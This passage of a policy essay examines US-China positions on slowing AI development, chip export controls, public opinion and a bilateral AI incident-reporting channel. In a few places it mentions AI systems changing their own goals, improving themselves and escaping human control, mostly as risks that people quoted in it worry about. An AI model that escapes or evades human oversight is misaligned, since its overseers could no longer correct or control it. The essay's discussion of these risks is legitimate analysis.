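Amodei's plan deals with an American government's most likely objection to a pause, that it would let China catch up. For the same reason, the plan offers China less. If the United States slowed down only as much as its lead allowed, China would be safer from an American accident but still behind. If the plan also depended on chip controls to preserve that lead, Beijing might see it as a way of holding China back.

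Shortly after Amodei and Altman published further warnings on 30 November, several Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the American calls for a slowdown, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that scientific evidence and the market should decide the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with their own interests.

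Their position still took some account of the danger. Gao would restrict systems that might exceed their designed limits or change their own goals, which is much of what people who fear loss of control worry about. Gong compared AI with civil aviation, which has kept growing under safety standards and compulsory accident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, said that AI had already begun to help improve itself, but he preferred constant oversight to a slowdown. These men advise the government but don't speak for it. If officials share their views, China may be more willing to agree to accident reporting than to a limit on development.

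China also has its own reasons to talk about cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, asked at an event in Shenzhen on 7 November why AI could not be mainly a field for cooperation, with competition kept within limits. Cui also wanted both sides to stop stretching the idea of national security and to remove barriers to exchanges in technology and education, according to 吳真銘's article *中美AI博弈｜崔天凱指美切走大蛋糕* on the Hong Kong site HK01. Fewer barriers would help China catch up. Carr was suspicious of appeals to a common interest when they came from the most powerful countries, but a country in second place can also choose the version of the common interest that suits it.

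### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American opponents of a slowdown usually assume that China is racing to build superintelligence. The best evidence for this comes from Chinese companies. Alibaba has announced a plan to build it, and the founder of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, has said his company's goal is AGI. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese armed forces also want AI to help them make decisions faster than an enemy can. That is a reason to worry about military competition, but software that helps a commander react quickly is far from superintelligence.

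The Chinese government's public plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chinese companies have also given away many of their best models, which a state counting on a decisive secret lead probably would not allow. But the companies might stop once they were ahead, and a secret state programme would leave few public traces.

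China's low orders for American chips also suggest that it is not in an all-out race. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. A government that expected a race to end within two or three years would probably want every chip it could get, while one preparing for a much longer contest might accept slower progress now to avoid depending on the United States later. But Bessent has an interest in making his policy look successful, and Chinese companies may have been getting computing power in other ways, such as renting it abroad, which the new American rule was meant to stop.

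The evidence that the United States sees itself in a race is clearer. According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI, and several American companies openly aim to build superintelligence. A Chinese official could cite these statements to argue that China must hurry, just as Americans cite Alibaba's announcement to argue that the United States must.

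Whether Beijing has decided to race may also matter less than it seems. If Xue is right that AI has begun to help improve itself, a Chinese or American company could end up building a dangerous system while competing for ordinary customers, and governments would face the same danger whether or not they had chosen to race.

### Whose interest is the national interest?

A government may fail to serve its own population even when it claims to pursue the national interest. The trade in AI chips is an example. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, lobbied for permission to sell more advanced chips to China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let the company sell H200s there in return for a quarter of the revenue. The sales would earn money for Nvidia and the American government but shrink the lead that Trump said he wanted to protect.

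American policy became stricter in November 2026 after a scandal. Huang resigned after reports of his relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. The scandal brought more criticism of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over his department's record in keeping advanced chips from China. Two other parts of the government then wrote the new rule. Nothing in these events suggests that anyone had changed their estimate of how dangerous AI was.

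Companies' interests differ. Nvidia profits when more countries buy chips, while American AI developers benefit if their Chinese competitors can't get them. Developers that call for slower progress may also gain if the rules keep newer rivals from catching up, which is presumably what Gong meant. But they would lose revenue if a slowdown delayed their own products, so self-interest doesn't fully explain their warnings.

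Elections give American leaders reasons to prefer results that voters can see, such as a large soybean order, over preventing AI accidents, which voters would not notice. The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections when Trump flew to Shenzhen, and he said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought farm trade would be easier to advance than AI or chips and could help Trump in agricultural states. Trump also told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. That may reassure Xi for now, but Trump has two years left in office and his successor may see things differently.

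The American public seems more worried about AI than its president. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its wording deserves some caution. A 2024 Ipsos survey found that only 39% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 83% of Chinese respondents. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are probably richer and more urban than the country as a whole. Even so, Chinese leaders probably face less public pressure to slow down.

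American worry about advanced AI has not yet changed policy much. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the sabotage proposal described earlier and now chief AI officer at Meta, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But the White House and the leading companies would resist a law requiring one, and Trump could veto it.

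Trump's own beliefs may therefore matter more than any of these pressures. Someone who thinks AI is almost completely good will probably think catastrophe too unlikely to justify a general halt. If Trump came to think the chance of catastrophe was 10%, he could favour a halt without caring any more about the rest of the world.

### What the incident channel shows

The United States and China seem to be in one kind of game over accidents and another over speed. Neither wants an accident to start a war, and each gains from being able to explain itself quickly. For serious incidents that the other side would probably trace, the game is close to the one called Harmony, because a government would want to send a warning even if it doubted it would get one in return.

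The behaviour of the United States and China over the speed of AI development looks more like Deadlock. In a trust dilemma, we might expect at least one of them to offer to slow down if the other did, but neither appears to have done so publicly. This isn't conclusive, since a leader who wants a mutual limit may hide that preference while bargaining. But Oye's advice to suspect Deadlock first seems sensible here.

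The incident channel is weak evidence that either country would accept real limits on AI. Agreeing to it does not require them to give up any chips, models or training time, so a government that would never accept such limits has as much reason to sign as one that would. The channel is also compatible with both aims that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, described in early December. He said the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region.

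The talks may even depend on Trump's belief that the United States is ahead, which Chan thinks makes him feel freer to approve them. If so, they could become harder to sustain as China narrowed the gap, when both sides would also have more reason to cut corners on safety. Chan considers any AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, though he still sees the dialogue as a way to build some confidence between them.

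The United States and China would give stronger evidence of a willingness to cooperate if they legally required AI companies to report accidents, set deadlines for passing those reports on, and agreed on a list of what counts as an incident. Each step would mean giving up some secrecy or freedom of action. These steps could also change what governments believe. Yuyuan Tantian argues in its commentary that without a reporting system, nobody can collect enough cases to learn how the danger is developing. A leader who regularly received reports of agents escaping human control might come to take the risk more seriously. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
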